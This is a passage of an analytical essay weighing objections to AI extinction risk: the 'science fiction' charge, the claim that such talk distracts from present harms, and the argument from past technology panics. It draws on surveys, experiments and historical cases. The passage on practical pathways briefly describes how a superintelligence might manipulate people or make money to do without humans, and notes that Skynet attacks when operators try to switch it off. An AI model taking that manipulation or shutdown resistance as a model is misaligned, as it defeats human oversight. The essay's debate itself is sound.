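Part of this can be checked. In February Anthropic did drop its commitment to pause development on its own if its safety measures were inadequate. Its filing for the share sale did describe a "virtuous cycle" in which each Claude model helps to build the next, as Mint reported. Facts about Anthropic's conduct are the right kind of evidence for the signatories' conclusion that "Anthropic is not a safe AI company", but they would be poor evidence that its warnings are false. Tegmark thinks that the warnings are true, and that this is why the conduct is so bad.

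According to Exame's *'A Anthropic não é uma empresa de IA segura'* (2026), the list of names included Pinker, who has spent years arguing against AI doom, and Guillaume Verdon, a leading voice of accelerationism, the movement that wants AI to advance as fast as possible. Both men could believe that Anthropic had broken its promises without changing their minds about extinction. The Dossier nevertheless attributed the statement to "a group of prominent AI doomers" and mentioned neither of them.

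## Calling the danger science fiction

"Science fiction" comes closer to being an objection than the insults "Luddite" and "cultist" do, because it describes what people believe rather than the people themselves. Some who use the phrase have a serious objection in mind.

### Two camps with one complaint

Some enthusiasts defend AI by calling the danger science fiction. In *Malevolent superintelligence?*, a columnist for the London business newspaper City AM admires what AI is doing in health, space and agriculture, and has no patience with Nick Bostrom, the philosopher whose 2014 book *Superintelligence* brought the danger to a wide audience. Bostrom imagined a machine that uses up the world's resources to make as many paperclips as possible. The columnist calls this "very early science fiction indeed", because it resembles Goethe's 1797 poem *The Sorcerer's Apprentice*. Barnett, Erdil and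 Besiroglu (2025), the founders of Mechanize, a start-up that wants to automate as much human work as possible, prefer the word "stories". In *Unfalsifiable stories of doom*, they reply to critics who say that their work will destroy the world. They complain that those critics have no standard argument to answer.

Some of the AI industry's fiercest opponents say much the same. After Geoffrey Hinton began warning the public in May 2023, Mittelstadt and Wachter (2023), two professors at the Oxford Internet Institute, urged people to notice when "sci-fi is dressed up as science". In Scientific American's *AI Causes Real Harm. Let's Focus on That over the End-of-Humanity Hype*, Emily Bender, the linguist who called the 2023 extinction statement a media stunt, and the researcher Alex Hanna wrote of "the fantasy of all-powerful machines possibly going rogue". They wanted readers to think instead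 about wrongful arrests, deepfake pornography, and discrimination in housing and health care. An October 2026 essay in Prospect quotes Jack Stilgoe, who studies science policy at University College London, warning against regulations built "around a future fantasy".

The founders of Mechanize want to get on with building, while Bender and Hanna want governments to restrain AI companies because of what their products already do. The two camps also disagree about the technology. Bender and Hanna compared language models to "enormous Magic 8 Balls", after the toy that answers questions at random. If language models are that limited, they can't wipe out humanity or transform medicine, so an enthusiast who borrows this argument has to give up most of his own argument for AI.

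In 2023, four academics and technologists, including Richards and Blaise Agüera y Arcas, a vice president at Google, took a position between the camps in *The Illusion Of AI's Existential Risk*. They called extinction by superintelligent AI "a well-known Hollywood plotline" and asked regulators to concentrate on surveillance, disinformation and military misuse. The essay is much more hopeful about AI than anything by Bender.

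Calling the danger science fiction is sometimes only ridicule. When Coxon and Hubinger gave their warnings in September 2026, a writer for the website Defector told readers that "Autocorrect will not be exterminating humanity" and that Claude would not tell their smart refrigerators to eat them. Neither man had said that current systems would do such things. The writer made a better point in saying that people in the industry want the public to accept AI as inevitable and to argue only about how to build it. The writer also said that people in the industry did not want AI development slowed, which Amodei contradicted within days. But Amodei still considers a halt infeasible, so the complaint about inevitability is still valid.

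People who ridicule the danger as science fiction may mean that the idea came from novels and films, that fiction makes it seem more likely than it is, that nobody has explained how it would happen, or that discussing it draws attention away from harm AI is already doing. Only the third argument bears directly on whether the danger is real.

### Whether it matters where the idea came from

Judging a claim false because of where it came from is the genetic fallacy, and the City AM columnist comes close to committing it. In Goethe's poem, an apprentice orders a broom to fetch water and can't make it stop. Bostrom's machine resembles the broom, but programmers can make the apprentice's mistake whether or not it first appeared in a poem.

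The AI risk claim has precedents in fiction. The Prospect essay lists Mary Shelley's *Frankenstein* (1818), Samuel Butler's *Erewhon* (1872) and Karel Čapek's play *RUR* (1920), in which artificial workers from an assembly line rebel and exterminate humanity. Some of the first scientists to take the danger seriously had read such books. In a 1951 talk, Alan Turing said we should expect machines to take control at some stage, and referred his audience to *Erewhon*. In 1965 the mathematician I. J. Good, who had worked with Turing during the war, described an intelligence explosion and remarked that hardly anyone outside science fiction mentioned the need to keep an ultraintelligent machine under control.

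Newspapers had also raised the alarm by then. According to a 2018 Oxford University Press blog post, when Turing's early computers appeared, one newspaper suggested that humans might become extinct, the "victims of their own brain products". The press found a pilot model of one machine almost as frightening as the atom bomb.

The atom bomb first appeared in a novel, H. G. Wells's *The World Set Free* (1914), in which airmen drop "atomic bombs" by hand and the bombs keep exploding long after they land. Wells had been reading the chemist Frederick Soddy on the energy stored in radium, and in the novel a scientist learns how to release such energy in 1933. In September 1933, Ernest Rutherford, the discoverer of the atomic nucleus, told a scientific meeting in Leicester that anyone who looked for a source of power in the transformation of atoms was talking "moonshine".

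Leo Szilard, a Hungarian physicist who had recently fled Germany, read about the speech in *The Times*. He later recalled that he was crossing a London street when he saw how Rutherford might be wrong. If an atom struck by one neutron gave off two, those two could strike other atoms, and the reaction would multiply. Szilard patented the idea, though he did not yet know of any element that would sustain such a reaction. He later assigned the patent to the British Admiralty to keep it secret. He said he knew what a chain reaction would mean because he had read Wells's novel, which he had done the year before he had the idea. Chemists in Berlin discovered in 1938 that uranium atoms split, and in 1945 the United States destroyed Hiroshima with an atomic bomb.

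In 1933, someone who dismissed atomic bombs because a novelist had invented them would have been badly wrong, even though Rutherford, the world's leading nuclear physicist, would have agreed with the conclusion. Rutherford had a better reason, which was that every method he knew used far more energy than it released. He was right about those methods, but he wrongly assumed that nobody would find another.

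People remember this case because Wells made a good guess. He also wrote about a time machine, an invisible man and an invasion from Mars, none of which has come true. His atomic bombs show that a danger described in a novel can be real, but they don't make other fictional dangers more likely.

A belief's origin in fiction matters when nothing else supports the belief. Suppose a man fears an invasion from Mars and can cite only *The War of the Worlds* as his reason. He has no evidence, and he should fear Martians no more than he would if Wells had never written the book. Likewise, someone whose fear of AI rests entirely on *The Terminator* should drop it or find a better reason. But readers of Wells's *The World Set Free*, which imagined atomic bombs, had Soddy's chemistry as well as the novel. People who accept the AI risk claim also give reasons, such as the lack of a plan for aligning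 a superintelligence. A critic could try to show that these reasons are weak and that only the films make them persuasive, but naming the films doesn't show this.

A resemblance to fiction is also very easy to find. *Hopes and Fears for Intelligent Machines in Fiction and Reality* (2019), by Stephen Cave and Kanta Dihal, surveys 300 fictional and nonfictional works and identifies four hopes, each with a matching fear. For instance, machines may free us from work or make us redundant, and they may give us power over our enemies or rise up against us. A report on AI narratives from the Royal Society, Britain's national academy of science, traces such stories back to Homer's *Iliad*. After almost three thousand years of them, nearly anything AI might do will resemble one. That would be true whether AI turned out deadly or harmless, so the resemblance is very weak evidence either way.

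### Why a vivid story seems likely

A better argument is that fiction distorts our sense of what is probable. Eliezer Yudkowsky is one of the argument's best-known defenders, and also one of the people critics most often accuse of writing science fiction. In a 2007 essay he complained that more than half the time he brought up advanced AI, the first thing he heard was a reference to *The Terminator*, *The Matrix* or Isaac Asimov's robots. He called this mistake generalising from fictional evidence.

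Yudkowsky thought that people treat a film as if it were a historical case from another planet much like ours, even though they don't believe what they see in it. They then ask whether the future will be like one film or another, although there is no reason to expect either. A film is a poor guide because a storyteller has to pick a single course of events, whereas an analyst can give one outcome a 30% chance and another a 20% chance, or say that she doesn't know.

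Screenwriters also choose what is exciting. Yudkowsky quoted Bostrom's remark that nobody makes films in which humanity suddenly dies out without warning and nothing replaces it. Such an ending would be dull to watch, though it may be much more probable than human heroes beating an army of robots.

Bostrom's example shows that fiction can reassure people as well as frighten them. In films, the enemy is usually visible, and humans have time to organise and tend to win. Someone who expected the same of a real struggle with a superintelligent system would be too confident. Asimov's robots are reassuring in another way, because they obey built-in laws against harming people, although many of his plots depend on those laws going wrong. In the University of Cambridge's *From Homer to HAL*, Dihal calls the laws "a storytelling device" and finds it "slightly terrifying" that a US Navy report referred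 to them.

The argument also applies to Yudkowsky's own side. *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, which he published with Nate Soares in 2025, contains a long imagined account of an AI destroying humanity. The subheading of James Ball's Spectator review, *The end is nigh* (2025), calls the book a blend of "third-rate sci-fi" and other faults. The scenario *AI 2027* gives dates for its catastrophe. Dates and names make a scenario easier to picture but less likely, because every detail is another thing that has to come true. If a story has ten steps, and each has an 80% chance of following from the last, the whole story has only about an 11% chance of coming true.

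People who write scenarios can reply that they are illustrating one way among many. That is fair, because the AI risk claim does not depend on any particular route and may be more probable than all the published stories about it. But readers should then let a scenario raise their confidence only as much as its reasons justify, which is hard when the story is gripping. A humanities scholar interviewed for *Expert views about missing AI narratives* said that the "wonderful stories" in books by Bostrom and Max Tegmark make this kind of risk easy to talk about, which doesn't mean that it is the greatest risk.

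### What films do to public opinion

Researchers have studied whether science fiction has frightened the public, and they have found weaker effects than either camp might expect. The best-known experiment concerns autonomous weapons, which choose and attack targets without a human decision. Campaigners for a ban call these weapons "killer robots", and supporters of the weapons accuse the campaigners of using Hollywood to scare people.

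The political scientists Kevin Young and Charli Carpenter tested this accusation in a study published in 2018, which they describe on the political science website Good Authority. They asked a representative sample of 1,000 Americans about autonomous weapons, and varied whether the questions used the term "killer robots". They also asked which hit films and series people had seen from a list that included several about killer robots. Half the sample answered the film questions first, so that they would have science fiction in mind when asked about the weapons.

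Neither the label nor the reminder made a significant difference overall. Carpenter had found the same about the label in an earlier survey and concluded that people fear killer robots because the weapons are frightening, whatever they are called. When the researchers let people explain their fears in their own words, only a few mentioned science fiction.

Young and Carpenter found that people who had watched a lot of science fiction were more opposed to autonomous weapons, especially if they had answered the film questions first. The researchers didn't assign people to watch films, so this may mean only that fans of robot films have thought more about robots. The effect of answering the film questions first is better evidence, because the researchers controlled the order of the questions, but it appeared only among the most devoted fans.

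The experiment couldn't measure the effect that decades of films had already had. *Exciting, Useful, Worrying, Futuristic* (2020), a study of opinion in eight countries, cites a 2016 CBS News survey in which only 19% of respondents had seen none of several AI films, such as *The Terminator*. If nearly everyone already knows the story, mentioning it again will change little, and researchers can't find a comparable group of Americans who grew up without it. The experiment also measured opposition to a weapon, which is different from belief in human extinction.

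Cave, Dihal and Kate Coughlan surveyed British opinion in *Scary Robots*. They gave people a short definition of AI and asked how they felt about the four hopes and four fears from the earlier study of 300 works. Six of the eight, including at least two of the hopes, worried more people than they excited. But the survey had no comparison group of people who had never met these ideas, and a person might worry about losing her job to a machine without having seen a film about it. The survey shows that the old stories match what people feel about AI, but not whether the stories caused those feelings.

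News coverage in those years does not seem to have been especially grim. According to the same eight-country study, an analysis of New York Times articles found that reports on AI had consistently been more optimistic than pessimistic. All these results predate ChatGPT, and most of the public then had little experience of AI to compare with what they had seen on screen.

### Whether anyone has described how it would happen

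Someone who forecasts that a machine will end the world should be able to say what steps might lead there, even though a novelist can skip them. Richards and colleagues made a careful version of this objection. They pointed out that people supply AI with its electricity, chips and networks, so a superintelligent system would have good reason to keep us alive. It could do without us only if machines ran everything from mining to chip factories. Getting there would take a long time, and people could stop at each stage.

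*Examining Popular Arguments Against AI Existential Risk* (Swoboda, Uuk and colleagues, 2025) replies that most of these checkpoints come too late. It says a superintelligence could make money on the markets or manipulate people into helping it. This may be right, but someone who answers every practical difficulty by saying that a superintelligence would be clever enough to overcome it is rather like a novelist who always gives the hero the right gadget. The reply needs details that an engineer or a biologist could check, and Noah Smith at least tries to provide some in his scenario of an engineered virus.

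Critics sometimes demand details that the usual argument for AI risk doesn't need. Bender's main point in *Science fiction AI is nowhere near reality* (2026), Tech Policy Lab's summary of an interview with her, is that today's tools have little in common with the thinking, feeling machines of fiction. The argument requires only a machine that is good at achieving its aims, not one with feelings. Skynet, the military computer in *Terminator 2*, attacks humanity because its operators try to switch it off, so in this respect the film is closer to the argument than its reputation suggests.

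### Whether talk of extinction distracts from present harms

The fourth argument is that talk of a future AI catastrophe draws attention away from present harms. In June 2023 the journal *Nature* published an editorial headlined "Stop talking about tomorrow's AI doomsday when AI poses risks today", which compared such talk to a magician's sleight of hand. The editorial argued that talk of an all-powerful machine encouraged investment, fed a race between nations, weakened the case for regulating companies and let a small group of technology executives dominate the debate.

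Others call apocalyptic fears a distraction but do not dismiss the danger. A House of Lords committee called such fears exaggerated and said they must not distract policymakers, but it would not rule out a catastrophe, according to *How could the United Nations Global Digital Compact prevent cultural imposition*. The article adds that people in poorer countries stand to lose most from the distraction, and cites misinformation in Kenya, which was a problem before chatbots existed. An October 2026 article in Arc Digital grants that extinction "deserves some attention" but calls apocalyptic fantasies a convenient distraction for anyone who opposes regulating existing AI.

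Calling something a distraction assumes that it deserves less attention than it gets, and nobody can judge that without some idea of how likely the danger is and how soon it might come. *Is Avoiding Extinction from AI Really an Urgent Priority?* (2023) makes the assumption explicit. It argues that global priorities should be urgent as well as important, and that signatories of the extinction statement who thought existing systems or their immediate successors might kill everyone should have been shutting down their data centres. By September 2026 Coxon was talking about the end of the decade. The argument will not convince anyone who accepts his timing, and rejecting that timing requires other reasons.

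It is still worth knowing whether the distraction happens. Swoboda and colleagues set the argument out as two premises and a conclusion:

1. Talk of existential risk from AI increases hype and investment, lets technology executives dominate policy discussions while they advocate self-regulation, lets AI companies frame public debate around future risks, and leads politicians to focus legislation on future AI.
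2. If such talk has these effects, it distracts from addressing the real harms that AI causes today.
3. Therefore, such talk distracts from addressing those harms.

The argument is valid, so anyone who rejects its conclusion has to reject a premise. Swoboda and colleagues doubt both premises. Investment in generative AI grew almost eightfold in a year, to $25.2 billion, but they think ChatGPT explains this more simply than talk of extinction does. Executives were prominent in policy debates long before AI, and in the tobacco and energy industries they usually played risks down. Governor Gavin Newsom of California signed several bills against deepfakes but vetoed one about catastrophic risks from the largest models. Against the second premise, they say that attention is not always zero-sum, since worry about one kind of harm from AI can spread to others. They concede that there may be some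 trade-offs, since money spent cleaning biased data, for example, may do little to prevent an AI takeover.

Newsom's choices show that politicians were still dealing with present harms, but not how much more they would have done if nobody had mentioned extinction, which is the critics' complaint. The examples also predate September 2026, when extinction became the main AI story in Washington for a while. Risto Uuk, who co-wrote the paper, works at the Future of Life Institute, and a critic might have chosen other examples.

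Richards and colleagues gave a stronger reason to expect a trade-off. Governments pass only so many laws a year, they said, and academics have limited time. Some measures may conflict. Restricting the open release of AI models might make it harder for a rogue system to emerge, but it could also make the industry less transparent and protect monopolies.

The philosopher Huw Price (2024), in *Big bang, low bar*, asks why we shouldn't care about both kinds of risk, since any sensible regulation has to deal with both. Brauner and Chan, in *AI Poses Doomsday Risks*, argue that work on today's problems could help prevent extinction. Richards and colleagues similarly argue that addressing present dangers would reduce the long-term one. Both sides therefore ought to support a good deal of the same work, whatever they think of each other's reasons.

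### Testing the distraction argument on the public

The best evidence on distraction comes from *Existential risk narratives about AI do not distract from its immediate harms* (Hoes and Gilardi, 2025). The two political scientists, both at the University of Zurich, ran three online experiments with 10,800 people in total, none of whom took part twice. They recruited 3,000 Americans in February 2024, 1,500 Americans and 1,500 Britons in May, and 4,800 Americans in June.

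In each experiment, some participants read five headlines with short introductions about AI as a threat to human existence. Others read about immediate harms or about benefits, and a control group read nothing. The researchers used ChatGPT to rewrite real headlines in the style of the New York Times so that style would not affect the results. Participants then rated what AI was capable of causing. In the later experiments, they also rated how likely various outcomes were within ten years and how much those outcomes would matter.

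The frightening headlines made people somewhat more afraid of catastrophe. On a five-point scale, ratings of AI's capability to cause one rose by 0.28 in the first experiment and 0.25 in the third. If the distraction argument were right about the public, ratings of immediate harms should have fallen at the same time. The table below shows how those ratings changed. Its last column gives the P value, which is the probability of a change at least that large arising by chance if the headlines had no effect, corrected for the number of tests. Researchers usually look for a value below 0.05.

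| Rating of immediate harms | Experiment | Scale | Change | Corrected P |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Capability | First | 1–5 | +0.18 | 0.00 |
| Capability | Third | 1–5 | +0.12 | 0.22 |
| Capability | Third | 1–10 | +0.14 | 0.56 |
| Likelihood | Second | 1–10 | +0.36 | 0.37 |
| Likelihood | Third | 1–10 | +0.07 | 0.71 |
| Impact | Second | 1–10 | −0.42 | 0.051 |
| Impact | Third | 1–10 | +0.11 | 0.67 |

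Six of the seven changes are increases, though only one is statistically significant. The exception, which is awkward for Hoes and Gilardi, came in the second experiment. People who had read about extinction thought that immediate harms would matter less, and the result narrowly missed statistical significance. It didn't recur in the larger third experiment, and a rough calculation from that experiment's figures implies that any true fall was probably no more than about 0.2 points out of ten. Reading about extinction may therefore distract people slightly from immediate harms, but a large effect is unlikely, at least right afterwards.

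Participants in the third experiment thought AI was more capable of causing immediate harms than existential ones, and more likely to cause them, whichever headlines they had read. Oddly, they rated the two kinds of harm about equally for impact. Anyone who took extinction literally would surely have rated it worse than biased software, so some participants may not have pictured extinction, or may have given a high score to anything serious.

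The experiments had other limits. Participants read five headlines once, but critics worry about years of coverage. The researchers recruited participants through Prolific, a website that pays people to take part in research, and balanced the samples only for ideology and gender. Participants could also give every danger a high rating, whereas a minister with time for one bill, or a foundation with money for one programme, has to choose among them.

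The experiments are therefore good evidence against the idea that hearing about extinction makes ordinary people stop caring about deepfakes or lost jobs. They are much weaker evidence about governments, funders and newspapers, which Stilgoe and the editors of *Nature* mainly had in mind. *Anthropomorphism in the age of Large Language Models* (2026), a review of research on treating AI as if it were human, makes the same distinction. It contrasts Hoes and Gilardi's result with the work of Domínguez Hernández and colleagues, who argue that influential plans for governing AI can overlook documented social and environmental harms. To settle the question about institutions, someone would have to compare the hearings, grants and news coverage devoted to those harms before and after extinction became a political subject.

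## Arguing from earlier technology scares that came to nothing

The best argument behind the Luddite label is that most of the disasters people predicted from earlier technologies never happened, so the one people now predict from AI probably won't either. This is ordinary inductive reasoning, so it deserves a proper test. It doesn't depend on anyone's motives, and a listener can use it without knowing anything about neural networks.

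### A history of technology panics

Adam Thierer, an American policy analyst, gave the argument its best-known scholarly form in a 2013 law review article on "technopanics". His examples were warnings about the internet. Politicians had said that sexual predators were overrunning social networks and that hackers would inflict a "digital Pearl Harbor", and Thierer thought both dangers much exaggerated. He explained that such scares recur because older people distrust what the young enjoy, bad news attracts audiences, and some companies and officials gain from fear. These pressures would produce alarm about AI even if AI were safe, so the alarm alone is weak evidence of danger.

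Thierer later helped to apply the idea to AI in *The AI Technopanic and Its Effects* (Weiss-Blatt, Thierer and Barkley, 2024), which traces how press coverage escalated. In 2022 reporters worried about copyright and about students cheating with ChatGPT. In February 2023 a New York Times columnist published his disturbing conversation with Microsoft's Bing chatbot, and that June Time magazine advertised its cover story with the words "THE END OF HUMANITY". The paper also lists signs that a piece of writing belongs to the panic, such as quasi-religious language, references to *The Terminator*, and demands for sweeping controls with no mention of their drawbacks.

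Weiss-Blatt and her co-authors grant that calling a reaction a technopanic doesn't make the technology harmless, which weakens the label considerably. Their definition, taken from Thierer, covers any intense public, political and academic response to a technology, and some technologies deserve one. The word ordinarily means fear out of proportion to the harm, but nobody can judge that without first estimating the harm. The signs on the list identify overheated writers, but those writers may still be right.

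The psychologist Amy Orben described how these scares develop in *The Sisyphean Cycle of Technology Panics* (2020). One of her examples is Mary Preston, an American paediatrician who in 1941 judged more than half of the children she had studied to be severely addicted to crime dramas on the radio and at the cinema. Orben's cycle has four stages:

1. Panic creation: a new technology becomes popular, usually with the young, and people connect it with some wider worry of the day.
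2. Political outsourcing: politicians take up the worry but leave scientists to find out whether it is justified.
3. Wheel reinvention: researchers start from scratch and ask much the same questions that their predecessors asked about the last technology.
4. No progress, then a new panic: the evidence comes too slowly to guide policy, and attention moves to the next technology.

Orben complains that research comes too late to tell whether the fears were groundless, though a sceptic might cite the cycle as proof that they were. In her account, a panic can end because the public has found something newer to worry about, without anyone having shown that the old technology was harmless. The radio scare does look silly now, but a historian who counted every finished panic as a false alarm would include some where the question of harm was never settled.

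Other failed predictions were of disasters on a larger scale than parents feared from the radio. James Lewis, of the Washington think tank CSIS, lists several in its *AI and Rumors of Impending Doom*. In 1964 the New Republic wrote that the world had entered an age of famine, but an age of obesity followed. In the early 1970s some writers thought that the planet could not sustain 4 billion people, and it now has 8 billion. In 2019 a pundit said that the next pandemic would kill tens of millions in a short time, but Lewis says Covid killed 7 million over three years.

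The last example doesn't support his argument well. Seven million is roughly the official count, and the World Health Organization estimated nearly 15 million excess deaths in 2020 and 2021 alone. The pundit had warned of a pandemic a year before it came, and his estimate of the toll was fairly close. A warning that something *might* happen can also be correct even if it never does. Lewis makes an exception for nuclear weapons, which he considers the only technology ever built that could cause an existential catastrophe, so he accepts that one such alarm was sound although the feared war has not happened.

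Palladium's *The Lifecycle of an Apocalypse* (April 2026) is more careful. It finds no popular fear of a technological apocalypse during the Industrial Revolution. Victorian intellectuals worried that coal would run out, but the public took little notice. The essay dates the first popular scare to the years after the First World War, when writers everywhere expected ever more powerful weapons to destroy civilisation. Fears of nuclear war, pollution, overpopulation, global warming and now AI followed. The essay concludes that the demand for such apocalypses greatly exceeds the supply, but grants that people should evaluate the reasoning behind each prediction separately.

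If Palladium's dates are right, Andreessen was wrong to trace this kind of fear back to the Luddites, who never predicted the end of the world. The record of false alarms is also shorter and less reassuring than it first seems. People in the 1920s who feared that the next war would end civilisation were wrong, but that war killed at least 60 million people. Antena 3's *Gândirea apocaliptică*, a Romanian version of a New York Times essay, places AI after climate change and Covid in a series of existential panics, but climate change and Covid both did a great deal of harm. It adds that some of these fears will prove more accurate than others.

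Many people base this argument more on their own memories of failed predictions than on a theory. *Will AI Kill Us All?*, in The American Conservative, describes how its writer practised hiding under a wooden school desk from Soviet missiles, and later heard that nuclear winter, and then climate change, would finish everyone off. Having outlived these predictions, he is sceptical about AI, although he says that this "is changing".

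### What fifty false alarms would prove

Suppose a historian counts 50 alarms about new technologies and finds that no catastrophe followed. She can't conclude that the chance of a catastrophe next time is zero, any more than a driver who has never crashed can conclude that he never will. In the eighteenth century, the French mathematician Pierre-Simon Laplace proposed that if something has happened *s* times in *n* trials, the chance that it will happen next time is (*s* + 1)/(*n* + 2). With no catastrophes in 50 alarms, this comes to 1 in 52, or about 1.9%.

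To derive the rule, let *p* be the unknown rate of catastrophes, and suppose someone who hasn't seen any evidence thinks every value of *p* between 0 and 1 is equally likely. The chance of 50 safe outcomes in a row is (1 − *p*)<sup>50</sup>, which is tiny unless *p* is small, so the safe record makes high rates very unlikely. The average of *p*, weighted by how likely each value now is, is 1/52.

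This calculation treats an alarm about AI as no different from an alarm about radio. Its result also depends on the historian's starting assumption. Another common assumption, which favours rates close to 0 or 1, would give about half the figure.

The choice of cases matters far more. Statisticians call the set of past cases behind an estimate its reference class. The table shows what Laplace's rule gives for several reference classes. The first three rows use invented numbers, and the last row uses the four alarms that Palladium lists before AI.

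| Reference class | Alarms | Catastrophes | Chance next time |
|---|---|---|---|
| Every fear about a new machine, food or medium | 500 | 0 | 0.2% |
| Fears about major technologies | 50 | 0 | 1.9% |
| The same 50, if five had come true | 50 | 5 | 11.5% |
| Popular fears that technology would end civilisation | 4 | 0 | 16.7% |

Nobody should take 16.7% as an estimate of the danger from AI, because the rule gives 50% with no past cases, and four cases are too few to move it very far. The more closely the past cases resemble the AI risk claim, the fewer there are, and the more the answer depends on the starting assumption. People who fear AI can also pick a class of past cases that suits them, such as meetings between a more capable species and a weaker one, which have often gone badly for the weaker one.

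A base rate is also only a starting point. A warning from the selective man in the earlier example, who was six times as likely to warn of a real danger as of an unreal one, would raise the historian's 1.9% to about 10.5%. Someone who stops at the base rate assumes that warnings about AI carry no information, and counting old alarms can't establish that.

Even a 1.9% chance does not refute the AI risk claim, which is only that the chance is not negligible. The induction is a good reason to think an AI catastrophe probably won't happen, and most people who warn about one would agree. Whether a chance of that size is enough to act on depends on how much harm would come from acting needlessly and how much from failing to act when it was necessary.

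### An audit of supposed false alarms

So far the historian has assumed that the 50 alarms were false. In 2013 Steffen Foss Hansen and Joel Tickner checked a similar list for the European Environment Agency. Critics had objected that the agency's earlier volume on dangers that governments had been slow to act on, such as asbestos, left out the false alarms.

Hansen and Tickner collected 88 cases that other writers had described as false alarms. They counted a case as a false alarm only if a government had acted to prevent the harm and later evidence showed that the action was unnecessary. Four cases passed: the American swine flu scare of 1976, the sweetener saccharin, food irradiation, and southern corn leaf blight, a fungal disease of maize. The worst mistake was the response to swine flu. The government vaccinated more than 40 million people against an epidemic that never came, and some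 of them died from a nerve disorder that doctors linked to the vaccine. Most of the other 84 cases involved real risks, unsettled scientific questions, or alarms on which no government had acted.

Hansen and Tickner wanted to know how often regulators overreact, so they excluded any alarm that governments ignored, even if it was baseless. Their result therefore doesn't show that 95% of all alarms are true, and a sceptic about AI would want to count the excluded ones. The unsettled cases don't help either side. The 88 cases were not a random sample of alarms. Deciding which risks are real takes judgement, and the two researchers who did so were sympathetic to precaution. The cases also came mainly from chemicals, food and disease, which may be a poor guide to AI.

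The audit shows that people who compile lists of false alarms are careless about what they include. If many items on such a list are real hazards, the historian's figure of zero out of 50 is probably wrong, and the third row of the table may be closer to the truth than the second.

### Disasters that people prevented

Some warnings look false in hindsight because people acted on them. In 1974 the chemists Mario Molina and Sherwood Rowland warned that chlorofluorocarbons, gases then common in spray cans and refrigerators, would damage the ozone layer, which shields life from ultraviolet light. The trade magazine Chemical Week reported that the chairman of DuPont, the largest manufacturer of the gases, called the theory "a science fiction tale". In 1985 British scientists reported a hole in the layer over Antarctica, and two years later governments agreed in Montreal to cut production of the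 gases. The layer is now slowly recovering, so someone too young to remember this might think the ozone scare came to nothing.

The millennium bug is harder to judge. Programmers had stored years as two digits, so many computers would have mistaken 2000 for 1900. Companies and governments spent at least $300 billion on repairs, by common estimates, and programmers took credit when very little went wrong on 1 January. In *Enlightenment Now* (2018), Steven Pinker replied that many countries and small companies had made no preparations and had no problems either. This is good evidence that much of the money was wasted, but it isn't conclusive, because small companies often used software that the supplier had already fixed and depended on banks and power companies that had made repairs. Pinker added that the episode did not mean that every warning was a false alarm.

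Anyone can excuse a failed prediction by saying that people heeded it, so the excuse needs evidence. Such evidence exists for the ozone warning, because scientists measured the damage while the gases were still accumulating. It is missing for OpenAI's 2019 warning about its language model GPT-2. OpenAI at first withheld the full version for fear that people would use it to mass-produce disinformation. It released the model nine months later, after finding no strong evidence of misuse, and the mass-produced disinformation did not follow. Nobody had prevented it, because by then anyone could download the model.

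### Extinctions that nobody could record

Counting past catastrophes has a further problem when the catastrophe is human extinction. If any such alarm had come true, nobody would be here to count it, so historians will always find zero extinctions, whether the risk was tiny or large. In 2010, Milan Ćirković, Anders Sandberg and Nick Bostrom called this blind spot the "anthropic shadow" and argued that it leads people to underestimate such risks.

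Some philosophers think humanity's survival is evidence about risk, even though nobody could have observed its extinction. John Leslie imagined a prisoner who survives a firing squad of expert marksmen. Although the prisoner could not have observed his own death, he would be right to suspect that they missed on purpose. By the same reasoning, eighty years of survival are some evidence that nuclear weapons are unlikely to kill everyone in any given year. Teruji Thomas argued in 2024 that being able to observe only survival does not bias the evidence. If he is right, historians can count the absence of past extinctions as evidence about the risk from earlier technologies. But this would not help them much with AI, because humans have no record of living alongside a system more capable than themselves.

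### Coffee and the noise in the night

Scott Alexander had attacked the argument from past scares well before he challenged Pinker. His *Desperately Trying to Fathom the Coffeepocalypse Argument* (2024) addressed a version that relied on a single example. Kings once tried to suppress coffee, and alcohol sellers campaigned against it, but coffee did no great harm, so AI won't either. Alexander said he couldn't understand why anyone found this persuasive. One false alarm shows that alarms can be false, which nobody denies, and he could reply with prophecies of mass death that came true. He considered several more charitable readings, such as that most technologies don't go wrong. He thought an argument by analogy needed at least a close analogy.

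The best reply is that the coffee story was only an illustration. People hear far more alarms than they can investigate, so they need a rule for ignoring most of them. The rule "Most threats don't materialise, especially when the person describing them has something to sell" has saved many people money. On this reading, the coffee story illustrates a base rate and a suspicion about motives. Both are respectable reasons for doubt, but a listener can't use either to identify which alarms are the exceptions.

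The atomic bomb is a much closer analogy than coffee. In 1942 Edward Teller, one of the physicists planning it, wondered whether the explosion might set fire to the atmosphere and kill everyone. This extinction alarm came from inside the project, and his colleagues knew it was false because they did the calculations before they tested a bomb. A sceptic can count the case as another false alarm, but it also shows why people should investigate such alarms.

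In *Heuristics That Almost Always Work* (2022), Alexander imagined a security guard who hears a noise every night and always decides it is the wind. He is right 99.9% of the time. His employer could replace him with a rock that has "it's not a robber" written on it, and nobody would notice until a robber came. Alexander made the same point about doctors who tell every patient not to worry, and experts who always say the volcano isn't erupting. Such people can build excellent records without looking at the evidence. They also make everyone else too confident, since each of them appears to have reached a separate judgement.

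Alexander's story describes a real failing, but it doesn't show that the guard should call the police every night. His job is to look out of the window, which takes little effort. A sceptic who has examined the case for danger from AI and found it weak has done the checking that the guard neglected, so Alexander's criticism doesn't apply to him.

### Pinker and Alexander

Pinker cited the millennium bug in his case against AI doom in *Enlightenment Now*, but he also made other arguments. He thought that people who predicted a takeover confused intelligence with the wish to dominate, two traits that happen to go together in humans because of how we evolved. He denied that intelligence was a single quantity that could grow without limit. He also found it absurd to think that engineers brilliant enough to build such a machine would put it in charge of the world without testing it.

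Pinker returned to the subject as language models improved. Aaronson (2022), in *Scott Aaronson and Steven Pinker debate AI scaling*, recalls an email discussion in which Pinker and the cognitive scientist Gary Marcus were struck more by the blunders of OpenAI's GPT-3, while Aaronson and Alexander were struck more by its abilities. In a 2023 exchange with the writer Richard Hanania, Pinker complained that people who feared AI piled one dubious assumption on another, so that their ignorance grew with each step. The economics blog Marginal Revolution reprinted the passage in *Steven Pinker on existential risk*. Hanania, in *Pinker on Alignment and Intelligence as a "Magical Potion"*, says that conversations with Pinker and the economist Robin Hanson had changed his views "quite a bit".

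The quarrel became public on 20 September 2026, when Alexander wrote on X that Pinker had done "enough calling us paranoid and preposterous" and should defend his position against someone who would push back. He also accused Pinker of spreading the idea that people fear AI because they are male or live unconventionally.

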